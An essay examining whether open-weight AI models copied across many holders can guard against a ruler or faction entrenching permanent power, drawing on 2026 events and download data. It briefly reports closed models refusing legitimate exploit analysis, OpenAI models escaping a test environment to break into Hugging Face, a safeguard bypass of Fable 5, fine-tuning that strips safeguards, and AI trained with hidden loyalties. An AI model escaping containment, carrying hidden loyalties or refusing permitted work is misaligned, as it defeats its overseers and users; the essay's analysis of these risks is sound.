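# Widely copied open-weight AI models as a reserve that no single actor can seize

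## What open-weight models are and what it means to hold one

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers the model learned in training, for anyone to download. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek are among the best-known families. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's knowledge or help, and the developer cannot recall every copy. This is the basis for a political argument that if capable AI is already on many private machines, no government, company or faction can keep it to itself, and so none can use a monopoly on AI to rule permanently. The strength of that argument depends on what a person with a copy of a model actually has.

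### Weights, training and inference

General-purpose AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each unit takes numbers x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the results:

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + … + b

Here b is one more learned number. A fixed function turns the sum into the unit's output, which passes to the next layer. "Weights" usually means all the learned numbers, including b. Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, has about 405 billion of them.

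Training finds good values for these numbers. The model makes a prediction about a piece of text, software measures the error, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. The developer repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first and largest stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Later stages refine the model, for instance by rewarding correct answers in mathematics.

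Inference is running the trained model to get outputs. The weights no longer change. The user's text goes in as numbers, the same multiplications and additions take place layer by layer, and an answer comes out. Inference doesn't require the training data or the cluster of chips used for training, but it does require computing power. It now requires more than it once did because many recent models write out long chains of intermediate reasoning before they answer, which improves the results on hard problems but takes more computation. Two people with identical weights can therefore get results of different quality if one can run the model for longer.

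A finished model is a set of files holding a long list of numbers, called weights. The files' total size is roughly the number of weights multiplied by the space each one takes, so 405 billion weights at 16 bits (two bytes) each come to 810 gigabytes. Copying the files takes only storage and network time, and the copy matches the original bit for bit. A government's opponents could keep a leading model on a few hard drives even if they could never raise the money to train one.

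Those drives would hold less than the product most people know as "an AI". Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model such as GPT-5 from a system such as ChatGPT, which combines models with a chat interface, content filters, web access and links to other software. Someone who downloads weights has to find or build these other parts. The copy also stays as it was on the day of the download, so the developer cannot send it fixes and nobody can remotely weaken it or switch it off.

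### Closed, open-weight and open-source models

A closed model's weights stay with the developer, and other people can use the model only through the developer's own service or through hosts it approves. Some developers offer only an app, others let programmers send requests from their own software, and others let customers customise the model on the developer's machines. In all these cases, the provider can refuse a customer, change the model or end the service.

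Journalists and companies often call any downloadable model "open source", but the phrase has a stricter meaning. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* requires a developer to release the weights, the code used to prepare the data and train the model, and all the training data it can legally share, under terms that let others use, study, modify and share the result. When volunteers tested the definition, a handful of research models passed, including OLMo and Pythia, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed. Most downloadable models are only open-weight, which means their developers release the weights without meeting all the definition's other requirements.

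Weights are most of what is needed to keep AI out of one party's exclusive control, because they are enough to run a model and alter it. The missing data and code would matter if that party's opponents wanted to train a successor or find out what the developer had put into the model they were relying on.

Open-weight models made up more than half of the commercially available foundation models (large models that others adapt to many uses) in 2025, according to a count cited in *Balancing innovation transparency and risk in open weight models*, an OECD publication. The count does not measure how good the open-weight models were or how many people kept copies.

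A developer can publish the weights of a closed model at any time but cannot close an open one again. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) treat this asymmetry as a defining feature of open-weight models in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Most people get their weights from hosting platforms such as Hugging Face. A platform can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real obstacle for casual users, but this doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded. The French company Mistral released its model Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a protocol by which users pass pieces of a file directly to one another, so closing a single site would not have ended the distribution. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also describe release as irreversible, and both count this as a danger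 because criminals keep their copies too. People who see open weights as a protection against tyranny welcome the irreversibility.

### What a licence can forbid

Most releases come with a licence that states what users may do. Meta's licence for Llama 3.2 requires users to follow the law, including trade controls, and a separate acceptable use policy. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out must ask Meta for permission. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* repeats these terms. Many other models have far fewer conditions. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) found that 61.5% of the models on Hugging Face had standard open-source licences, while 12.1% had "responsible AI" licences, which prohibit particular uses. It named Qwen among the prominent model families without such prohibitions.

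A model's licence is separate from its weights, so the model runs just as well for a user who has broken every clause. Courts enforce the licence, so it constrains parties that a court can find and that have something to lose, such as large companies and cloud providers. The legal basis for enforcement is also unsettled, since the Open Source Initiative leaves open whether copyright covers weights at all.

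Many developers pay little attention to licence terms. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced licences across 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects and found that restrictive clauses were dropped in 35.5% of the cases where a model went into an application. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that models built on other models similarly drift from restrictive licences towards permissive ones. Both studies describe commercial and hobby work in places where rights-holders seldom sue, so they are poor evidence about a country whose police search homes for forbidden software. But such a government would be unlikely to rely on Meta's contract terms to enforce its ban. Licences also do little to restrain the government itself, which can run the same files in breach of them.

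### How holders alter a model

People who have the weights can change them, and four terms for this recur in the debate.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, to change its behaviour or add a skill. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on medical notes, or a language community on texts in its own language. The NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, says this typically takes much less expertise, money and computing power than training a new model. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's safeguards, which are its trained refusals of dangerous or forbidden requests. A dissident seeking advice on evading surveillance could remove them, as could a secret policeman seeking help with drawing up lists of dissidents.

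Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, which usually reduces the model's quality somewhat. Going from 16 bits to 8 shrinks Llama 3.1 405B from 810 gigabytes to 405. A derivative model is one made by altering a published model, for example by fine-tuning or quantising it. Derivatives can themselves be published and altered again.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. DeepSeek used its reasoning model R1 to produce small distilled versions, including one with 8 billion weights that can run on a personal computer. The method needs only the stronger model's outputs, so it can transfer some of a closed model's ability to an open one without anyone obtaining the closed model's weights.

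### The entrencher and the reserve

The opponent in the argument about open weights is an entrencher, meaning a ruler, government, company or faction trying to make its hold on power permanent. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study of how a small group could use AI to seize a state, identifies heads of state, leaders of AI companies and military officials as the most likely to try, and its scenarios include an example of each.

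A head of state might put AI systems throughout the government and the army that are trained to place presidential orders above the law. The leadership of an AI company might build hidden loyalties to itself into the company's models and wait until other institutions depended on them. A military faction might gain control of enough autonomous weapons to take the capital. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions where the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

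Dictators have so far depended on other people. Soldiers can refuse to shoot, officials can stall and workers can strike. Forethought argues that a ruler who could replace all of them with obedient machines might stay in power indefinitely. Its April 2025 study assumes AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as planning, weapons design and hacking, which is well beyond anything that existed at the time. The study also treats exclusive access to such systems as a danger in its own right, and widely held copies might reduce that danger.

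The reserve is the stock of capable model copies that an entrencher's opponents could still use after losing access to other AI. It excludes copies in data centres that the entrencher controls, copies on the laptops of the entrencher's supporters, and copies whose owners have no machine able to run them. Download figures are therefore a poor measure of the reserve's size, and they can also miss copies that people share privately.

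A mild version of the situation occurred in July 2026, after OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) reports that Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with two closed models, Claude Opus and Fable, but they refused much of the work because their safeguards treated analysing an exploit like launching one. Hugging Face then got useful results from a quantised version of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. An open model did replace closed ones that had become useless for the job, but nobody was trying to stop Hugging Face, a company full of AI specialists, from finding a substitute.

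### From having a copy to changing who rules

Suppose a president suspends the courts and orders every AI provider in the country to close the accounts of opposition parties and independent newspapers. One editor still has the weights of a strong open model on a drive in her desk. She may not be able to run it, since the largest models need specialised chips that a newspaper office is unlikely to own. If she can run it, it must also be good enough for the task. Translating leaked documents is fairly easy, but getting past censorship software is much harder if the censors use frontier models, the most capable in existence at the time, to close each gap as it opens. Even if the model does everything she needs, her work may change nothing, because the readers who see her proof of corruption may already believe the president is corrupt and have no means of removing him.

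Someone can possess a model but be unable to run it, run it but find it inadequate for the task, or complete the task without having any political effect. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) draw a related distinction between releasing a model and making it accessible. They say accessibility depends on resources such as chips and money, on technical usability, and on whether the model suits the user's purpose. They had ordinary users and researchers in mind, whose main difficulties are cost and skill. The editor has these difficulties too, and her government may also seize her computer.

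Their scheme does not cover political effects, and writers on openness seldom examine the kind that matters here. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.ai, which has an interest in the claim, do list "diffusion of power" among the benefits of open weights. By this they mean more competition among firms, wider access for poorer countries, and a larger set of people with influence over how AI develops. A country could have all of these and still have a president who refuses to leave office. To affect that, the editor's work would have to reach people who can still refuse the president something he needs, such as soldiers, officials or foreign lenders, and persuade them to refuse it.

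## The argument that open release guards against permanent rule

People often argue for open weights by saying that once a developer has published a model, no tyrant can take it back. That protects the editor who keeps a copy on a drive in her desk only if six things are true.

1. Many holders in many countries have copies.
2. No actor can confiscate or destroy them all.
3. Holders can run them without the entrencher's permission.
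4. The copies stay capable enough to matter.
5. They help the entrencher's opponents more than they help the entrencher.
6. They do what their holders want.

Any of these can be false while the rest are true. Millions of people might have copies, but a government could erase most of the copies if the owners had all stored them with three cloud companies. A copy might survive in a country where nobody can buy a suitable chip without a permit. A model that runs well may be five years behind the one the government uses. The secret police can download the same files as everyone else, and may have more use for them. The developer may also have given the model a hidden loyalty by training it to secretly serve a particular party's interests.

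### What follows from the six premises

If all six are true, no actor seeking permanent rule can keep capable AI to itself, and its opponents are better placed than they would be if every developer had kept its weights closed. Permanent rule would then be harder to achieve but still possible, since a government with an army can defeat opponents who have capable AI.

Because the argument concerns permanent rule, its premises must also stay true for as long as the ruler remains in power. A president who expects to govern for forty years can wait for today's models to become useless, unless somebody keeps publishing better ones. A reserve that lasted only three years could still be valuable if, during those years, the president was replacing judges and generals and enough of the old ones were still in office to refuse him.

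Because the argument needs every premise, modest doubts about each one add up. Someone who thought each premise was 80% likely, and independent of the others, would put the chance that all six are true at 0.8⁶, or about 26%. In practice, the premises affect one another. The more countries have copies, the harder it is to destroy them all, which raises the figure. But the models that fit on a home computer are generally less capable, so the third and fourth premises are less likely to be true together, which lowers it.

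Something usually survives when a premise fails:

| If this is false | This can still be true |
|---|---|
| Many holders in many countries have copies | The entrencher has to coerce several companies instead of one, and any of them might refuse or tell the press |
| No actor can confiscate or destroy them all | Opponents have AI until the searches are finished, and the searches alert the public |
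| Holders can run them without permission | Exiles and foreign supporters can run them, and hidden copies become useful if the ruler loses control of the hardware |
| The copies stay capable enough to matter | Old models can still do work that no adversary is trying to defeat, such as translating leaked documents |
| They help opponents more than the entrencher | The entrencher has no monopoly on AI, though it may be stronger than if nobody had published any |
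| They do what their holders want | Opponents can use models from developers who have no tie to the entrencher |

If copies are few, easy to seize, impossible to run or out of date, opponents of permanent rule are roughly as well off as they would have been without open release. But if the copies mainly help the actor seeking permanent rule, or secretly serve it, open release makes permanent rule more likely. A supporter of open release therefore needs more confidence in the last two premises, that the copies do neither of these things, than in the first four.

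### The order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

The strongest recent example of a closed model disappearing comes from the United States. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They shared the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners, for defending computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

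At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department in which Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, ordered it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for every customer. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the effect as the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Customers who used the models through Amazon's cloud also lost access. According to the British broadcaster LBC, Anthropic asked Amazon to revoke access for "all users in all regions".

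Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) adds that he threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for breaches. He relied partly on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power. The government did not publish the letter or consult the public. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026).

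Anthropic said the bypass had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports the government's version, as given by David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI. Sacks said that a trusted partner had demonstrated a serious bypass and that Anthropic had refused officials' request to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic later tested several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and said they found the same vulnerabilities. The company stood to benefit from that result, although more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had already signed a letter supporting its position.

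Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Rozenshtein, a law professor, noted reports that officials had no plans to impose the same controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. The order may have been a sincere security measure, a punishment, or some of both. Any of these would have looked the same to a customer whose model had stopped working.

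Lawyers doubted that the order was legal, because the Commerce Department had long treated remote use of software as not being an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three of the department's advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had the authority. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. The models still went offline in the meantime, because Anthropic complied with the order before arguing against it.

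The government restored access in stages and on its own terms. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to organisations on an approved list, which he reserved the right to change "at any time". He lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refused more harmless requests. It had also promised the government early access to future models that advance the state of the art in areas relevant to national security. A National Law Review article written after mid-July describes Mythos as still limited to approved US institutions. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reports that OpenAI had agreed to let the government approve every customer for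 its newest model, GPT-5.6.

Such a letter could not have done the same to a model with published weights, since it could only have stopped an American developer from distributing more copies. Four members of Congress raised a version of this point on 18 June, when they asked Lutnick whether open-weight models still in public use had the same capability that worried him in Anthropic's (Members of Congress, 2026). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that American export rules also contain an exception for widely disseminated software. A government bent on staying in power could repeal that exception, however.

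The episode is weaker evidence about tyranny. The order targeted foreigners rather than the government's domestic opponents, Anthropic's other models kept working, and Fable 5 was back in 19 days. An American newspaper that lost it could have switched to another closed model the same evening. But someone seeking permanent rule could copy the method. One letter to one company removed a leading model worldwide within hours, and the approved list that followed would work equally well for supplying allies and shutting out critics.

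Some customers started looking at open models. Dawn quotes a music company's founder who came to see them as an alternative after losing Fable 5. It also reports that the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter, a service that sends users' requests to many models, fell from 55% to 33% between January and June. Most of that period came before the order, and open models were already attracting users because they were cheaper. Requests sent through OpenRouter run on machines the users don't own, so this shift added little to the reserve.

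### Who makes the argument

Most people who defend open weights as a check on power worry about a few companies dominating a market, and far fewer discuss a ruler who refuses to step down.

The largest group did so six weeks after the Fable order, when more than 250 organisations, including Meta, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and Hugging Face, signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July. They argue that open weights let small firms and universities build on advanced models without training their own, force suppliers to compete, and free customers from depending on a single provider. They add that relying on a small number of closed models creates "single points of failure" and leaves critical technology "in the hands of a few providers". They ask policymakers to widen access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and tools, and avoid premature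 restrictions on open models.

These claims bear on the first and third premises, since they concern how many organisations have models and can run them on their own terms. But the signatories do not mention governments that might abuse AI or anyone trying to rule permanently, and by "sovereignty" they mean a customer's or a country's control over its technology. They list the irreversibility of release as a risk, while the political argument depends on it. Many signatories would profit from wider use of open models, particularly the chip makers and cloud companies that supply the machines to run them. Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a reply.

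Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, is more concerned about who gets to do research. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he objects that a handful of private companies increasingly decide who may work at the frontier and what they may study. His main example is a policy, since reversed, that let Anthropic silently degrade its model's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system. He appeals to democracy's distrust of concentrated power, but his remedy is a publicly and privately funded "research commons" where scientists could work at the frontier without joining one of those companies, and he explicitly rejects "openness at all costs". He also accepts that such a commons could not match the largest laboratories' budgets. If so, its models might well trail theirs, which would be a bigger problem for people resisting a government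 than for researchers.

Similar arguments were common before 2026. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in a July 2024 essay that open-source AI would keep power from concentrating in a few companies. He also expected wide deployment to let large actors check smaller bad ones, which is nearly the opposite of what the editor needs. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, warned that rules against open models would leave a few companies in control of the AI that people will rely on for much of their information. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, came closer to the political version in a 2023 essay, arguing that if AI is as powerful as those who want to restrict it believe, restricting it gives the few who keep access power over everybody else. Meta has since stepped back from advocating open models, according to Dawn.

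Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, makes the most general case in *I support it only if it's open source* (2025). He suggests that people who fear the rich and powerful will monopolise life extension, genetic enhancement or other radical technologies should demand openness instead of opposing the technology. Open technology, he argues, gives people in every country access, lets them produce it as well as use it, makes hidden features easier to find, and prevents a manufacturer from disabling a product remotely.

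Buterin then considers the usual alternative, trustworthy gatekeepers who allow good uses and block bad ones, and doubts that such gatekeepers exist. National governments would usually control them, and no powerful body has a duty to secure equal access between countries. He cites the Soviet Union's germ weapons programme, which continued despite a treaty banning it, and controls meant to prevent financial abuse, which have become a source of power for whoever runs them. The Fable order, ten months later, fits his description well, because a system for preventing misuse gave one government a list of who in the world could have the model.

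His essay is still an awkward source for the claim that frontier weights should be public. He names superintelligent AI among the few technologies he would not push forward, and he suggests that it may be right not to build a technology at all if it would let everyone harm everyone else. His idea of openness also ideally includes how a product was made, and most open-weight releases leave much of that out.

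The Fable order prompted some writers to treat the state as part of the problem. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that export controls and restricted releases could concentrate economic and political power in a few companies and US agencies, and that officials can use safety measures to discipline companies that defy them. It proposes keeping models open while strengthening computer security so that society can withstand their misuse. This is closer to the argument about entrenchment, though it concerns accountability in a democracy whose courts and elections still function.

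Opponents of open release often start from the same fact. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that open-weight models "cannot have a kill switch" and calls them "inherently unsafe in this way". The two sides disagree largely over who would be more likely to control such a switch when it mattered, a responsible authority stopping a disaster or an irresponsible one silencing its opponents.

### Exclusive access and the risk of coups

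The most detailed support for the political version comes from researchers at Forethought, who were not campaigning for open weights. Forethought assumes superhuman AI and argues that exclusive access to it could be enough for a small group to seize a country. The group could use it to develop autonomous weapons in secret, take over the military's existing robots and drones, or find weak points in the constitution. The case for a reserve rests mainly on Forethought's further point that a takeover would still be hard if everyone had the same capabilities, because different actors could keep one another in check.

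Forethought expects access to narrow in two ways. The number of leading AI projects may fall as training costs rise, as governments merge projects for security, and as the first project to automate AI research pulls ahead of its rivals. Within each project, leaders may replace researchers with AI systems and reserve the most dangerous capabilities for themselves. A chief executive or head of state could then have capabilities that even the project's staff did not know about, because no law at the time of the study required companies to disclose what their internal models could do.

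This account also implies that the reserve would let different actors keep one another in check only if they had access to comparable capabilities and enough computing power to use them. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them, and Forethought warns that if AI begins to speed up its own development, a delay of months could mean an enormous gap in capability. The group in its scenario might also run millions of copies at once. An opposition with a few machines and last year's weights would technically have broken the ruler's monopoly on AI but would still be hopelessly outmatched.

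Forethought's summary does not include publishing weights among its remedies. It recommends that developers share capabilities with multiple independent stakeholders so that no small group has exclusive access. Its recommendations for governments are to buy AI for critical systems from several providers and to avoid merging all development into one project unless other risks require it. It also calls for security strong enough to stop unauthorised people, including senior executives, from accessing models without guardrails. Open release would work against this, because people who hold the weights can remove the guardrails.

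Sharing with chosen stakeholders has its own weakness, which Lutnick's list exposed. A legislature, a court or an opposition party can use a frontier model through the developer's service only while the developer and the government allow it. If the weights were published, all of them would still have the model after their accounts were closed, as would whoever ordered the closure.

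## How widely Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen have been copied

The first premise of the argument is that many holders in many countries have copies. Most of the evidence comes from Hugging Face, the main hosting platform, which publishes a download count for every model. The counts for Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen together run into the billions, which leaves little doubt that small models have spread very widely. The counts are much weaker evidence about the large models that a ruler's opponents would most want, and they don't show which countries the copies went to.

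### Three release histories

| Release | Date | Total weights | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | February 2023 | 7 to 65 billion | Non-commercial research, by application |
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | 7 to 70 billion | Meta's own, most commercial use allowed |
| Llama 3 to 3.3 | April to December 2024 | 1 to 405 billion | Meta's own |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | 109 and 400 billion | Meta's own |
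| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | DeepSeek's own, some uses prohibited |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 671 billion, plus distilled models of 1.5 to 70 billion | MIT |
| Qwen2.5 | September 2024 | 0.5 to 72 billion | Apache 2.0 for most sizes |
| Qwen3 | April 2025 | 0.6 to 235 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | February 2026 | Up to 397 billion | Apache 2.0 |

When Meta announced the first Llama on 24 February 2023, it offered the weights only to researchers who applied individually. On 3 March someone posted a BitTorrent link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Other people uploaded copies to Hugging Face, which removed them after Meta sent takedown requests on 6 March. Two weeks later Meta got GitHub to remove a program that downloaded the weights.

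The requests got the weights removed from the sites but didn't affect copies people had already downloaded. Within days programmers had the smallest version running on an ordinary laptop, and academic groups began to publish models derived from Llama. One of these groups, the Vicuna team, complied with Meta's licence by publishing only the numerical differences between its model's weights and Meta's. The differences were useless without the original weights, so the team must have expected many people to have them, whether from Meta or from the leak.

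Meta failed to recall a leaked model even though it made its first removal request only three days after the leak. This is a limited test of whether a copied model can be seized, because Meta pursued hosting sites but not individual downloaders, and a company cannot search people's homes. By July, Meta had also changed its policy and published Llama 2 itself.

The later releases spread much further. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 language models and counts 476 million downloads of Llama by March 2026. The most popular version, which has 8 billion weights, had 152 million downloads by late May. Meta's terms for Llama 4 withhold rights from people and companies based in the European Union, but the files still work there.

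Users of online services have since moved on to newer models. In January 2025 Llama produced 37.4% of the open-model text on the routing service OpenRouter, but by August it had dropped out of the monthly top ten. Developers still chose Llama as the base for about a tenth of new derivative models in early 2026, so many people evidently kept working with copies of it.

DeepSeek has published fewer models, and most of them are very large. V3 and R1 are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each piece of text. R1 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights at a time, but anyone keeping a copy has to store all of them. Clubic's *La nouvelle route de la soie ?* reports that R1 came out under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the files with almost no conditions. V3's original licence prohibited some uses, including military ones.

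DeepSeek's models account for 47% of the downloads that Lambert and Brand recorded for models with more than 250 billion weights. By 23 May 2026, R1 had 24.8 million downloads and V3 had 16.5 million. DeepSeek had also distilled R1 into six smaller models built on Qwen and Llama. One of these, with 32 billion weights, had almost as many downloads as R1.

Updates to V3 and R1 followed during 2025, and the V4 series was in use by June 2026. That month V4 Flash processed 18.4 trillion tokens (fragments of text) on OpenRouter, more than any other model. The figure is Mozilla's and appears in @IT's *中国製AIが上位を占有、米国製AIに3倍差* (2026), a Japanese article on Mozilla's survey of open models.

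Alibaba first published Qwen weights in 2023, ahead of China's other big technology companies, according to China Daily (2026). It has since released models of almost every size, from ones that fit on a phone to ones that need a rack of specialised chips. Most are released under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that permits commercial use. Qwen passed Llama in total downloads in September 2025 and had 942 million by March 2026, by Lambert and Brand's count. Small models account for most of these downloads. In February 2026, six Qwen3 models, each with at most 8 billion weights, had as many downloads as all models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral and three Chinese developers combined.

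Alibaba kept some of its strongest models closed. It offered Qwen2.5-Max, released in January 2025, and Qwen3-Max, released that September, only through its own services. It said Qwen3-Max had more than a trillion weights. A group that had saved every Qwen file published by September 2025 would still not have had the best Qwen model.

### What Hugging Face's own logs show

The most careful count of downloads is in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), by Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, several of whom work at Hugging Face. The paper uses the platform's internal logs for June 2020 to August 2025 and covers 2.2 billion downloads. Because a raw count rises each time a program requests the same file, the study counts at most one download per user per day. It also excludes models with fewer than 200 downloads, which leaves only 851,000 of the platform's 1.88 million models but 97.6% of downloads.

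Old models still dominated the results because automated software kept loading them. One example is OPT-125M, a small and outdated model that developers of vLLM, a popular program for running models, download automatically whenever they test their code. Longpre and colleagues therefore calculated market shares only from downloads made within a year of a model's creation. This excludes a lot of automated traffic, but it would also exclude an activist's download of a two-year-old Llama that fits on her computer. The shares are therefore better for tracking which developers are on the rise than for measuring a reserve.

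| Who published the model | Share of downloads, all time | Share, models created August 2024 to August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaffiliated users | 38.7% | 33.8% |
| International or online groups | 11.3% | 23.8% |
| Organisations in China | 6.3% | 17.1% |
| Organisations in the United States | 27.5% | 15.8% |
| Organisations in the United Kingdom | 5.7% | 3.6% |
| Organisations in India | 0.9% | 3.4% |
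| Organisations in France | 2.2% | 1.0% |
| Organisations in Germany | 4.2% | 0.4% |

Google, Meta and OpenAI together had between 40% and 60% of downloads before late 2022. Their share then fell sharply as volunteers began adapting Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, and publishing the results. In the year to August 2025, DeepSeek had 9.6% of downloads and Qwen had 4.6%, and DeepSeek's R1 was the most downloaded new model. Downloads started to become more concentrated again after years of becoming less so.

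Other ways of counting give China and the United States much larger shares. DonanımHaber's Turkish article *Çin'in açık kaynaklı yapay zekâ stratejisi meyve verdi* cites Hugging Face's spring 2026 survey, in which Chinese models had 41% of language-model downloads in the year to February 2026 and American models had 36.5%. Longpre and colleagues count image and speech models as well as language models, and their table credits an adapted model to whoever adapted it.

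The table counts each download under the country where the model's developer has its headquarters. When a student in Nairobi downloads R1, China's share goes up, and the figures don't record that a copy has reached Kenya. Lambert and Brand classify models the same way. Both studies therefore measure who supplies open models, but the first premise is about who holds them.

The evidence for that is mostly anecdotal. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, mentions a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand that trains its own speech models, and farmers in East Africa who diagnose cassava disease on their own devices in fields with no signal. Mozilla also reports that after at least eight jurisdictions restricted hosted services, companies banned the services but kept running the weights on their own systems. These examples show that people on several continents hold open models, but not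 how many do or how capable their models are.

### Who repackages the models

The account lmstudio-community had 16.4% of downloads in the year to August 2025, more than any other account, including DeepSeek's and Alibaba's. It supplies models for LM Studio, a program for running them on a personal computer. The accounts comfy and mlx-community do the same for an image-making program and for Apple computers. All three mainly convert and compress models that others have trained. Together they had over 22% of downloads, according to Longpre and colleagues.

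Volunteers make nearly all converted versions of Qwen. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a short article on the platform's summer report, gives a count of 28,531 Qwen conversions in GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary machines. Alibaba's Qwen team published 54 of them.

Repackagers enlarge the reserve in practice, because a person with a laptop can run a quantised model but not the original. Each converted file that someone saves is a working copy, though slightly degraded. But the converted files are on Hugging Face alongside the originals, so the platform's closure would remove both hosted versions. Many holders also got their model from a volunteer whose name they don't know, which makes it harder to be sure what they are running.

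### The latest counts for Qwen

Hugging Face's summer report, published on 14 August 2026, counted 2.045 billion Qwen downloads so far that year. Fortune (2026) gives the corresponding figures for Google and Meta as 418 million and 227 million. Alibaba reported a higher figure for Qwen, more than 3 billion, which TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* notes came from an emailed company statement.

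News reports disagree about what Alibaba's number covers. Open Source For You's *Alibaba’s Qwen Surpasses 3 Billion Downloads Globally* describes it as six months of downloads. CCPIT, a Chinese trade promotion body, describes it as a running total across all platforms, including Alibaba's own hosting site, ModelScope. The second reading fits Hugging Face's count better. Either way, Hugging Face's figure is better to use because the platform counted all three companies the same way.

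Even that figure should be treated with caution, because Qwen's download total for part of one year is nearly as high as the total Longpre and colleagues found for the whole platform over five years. Open models became far more popular in the meantime, but the older study also removed repeated requests, which ordinary download counts include.

The counts of derivative models differ by even more. Alibaba claims over 300,000 for Qwen, while Hugging Face's summer report counted 151,448. Constellation Research quotes the report as saying developers were adding 180 to 210 a day. Hugging Face published its autumn survey, *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Reynolds, 2026), on 30 November. *Hugging Face最新报告* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news article on the survey, reports that the total had passed 170,000. That fits the daily rate, which would add roughly 20,000 in three and a half months.

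Most of these derivatives are adapters, small sets of extra weights that change how a model behaves when software combines the two. An adapter is often a tiny fraction of the model's size and does nothing alone. An earlier table from Hugging Face itself lists 134,553 Qwen derivatives, of which 94,320 (70%) are adapters, 28,908 are fine-tuned versions and 9,564 are quantised versions. The quantised count is hard to reconcile with the 28,531 GGUF conversions, so the platform evidently sorts these files in more than one way.

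If someone deleted every Qwen model, the adapters left behind would be almost useless. The adapters do show that tens of thousands of developers' projects have used a Qwen model, although many of the developers probably rented a machine briefly and kept no copy of the model.

### What a download count leaves out

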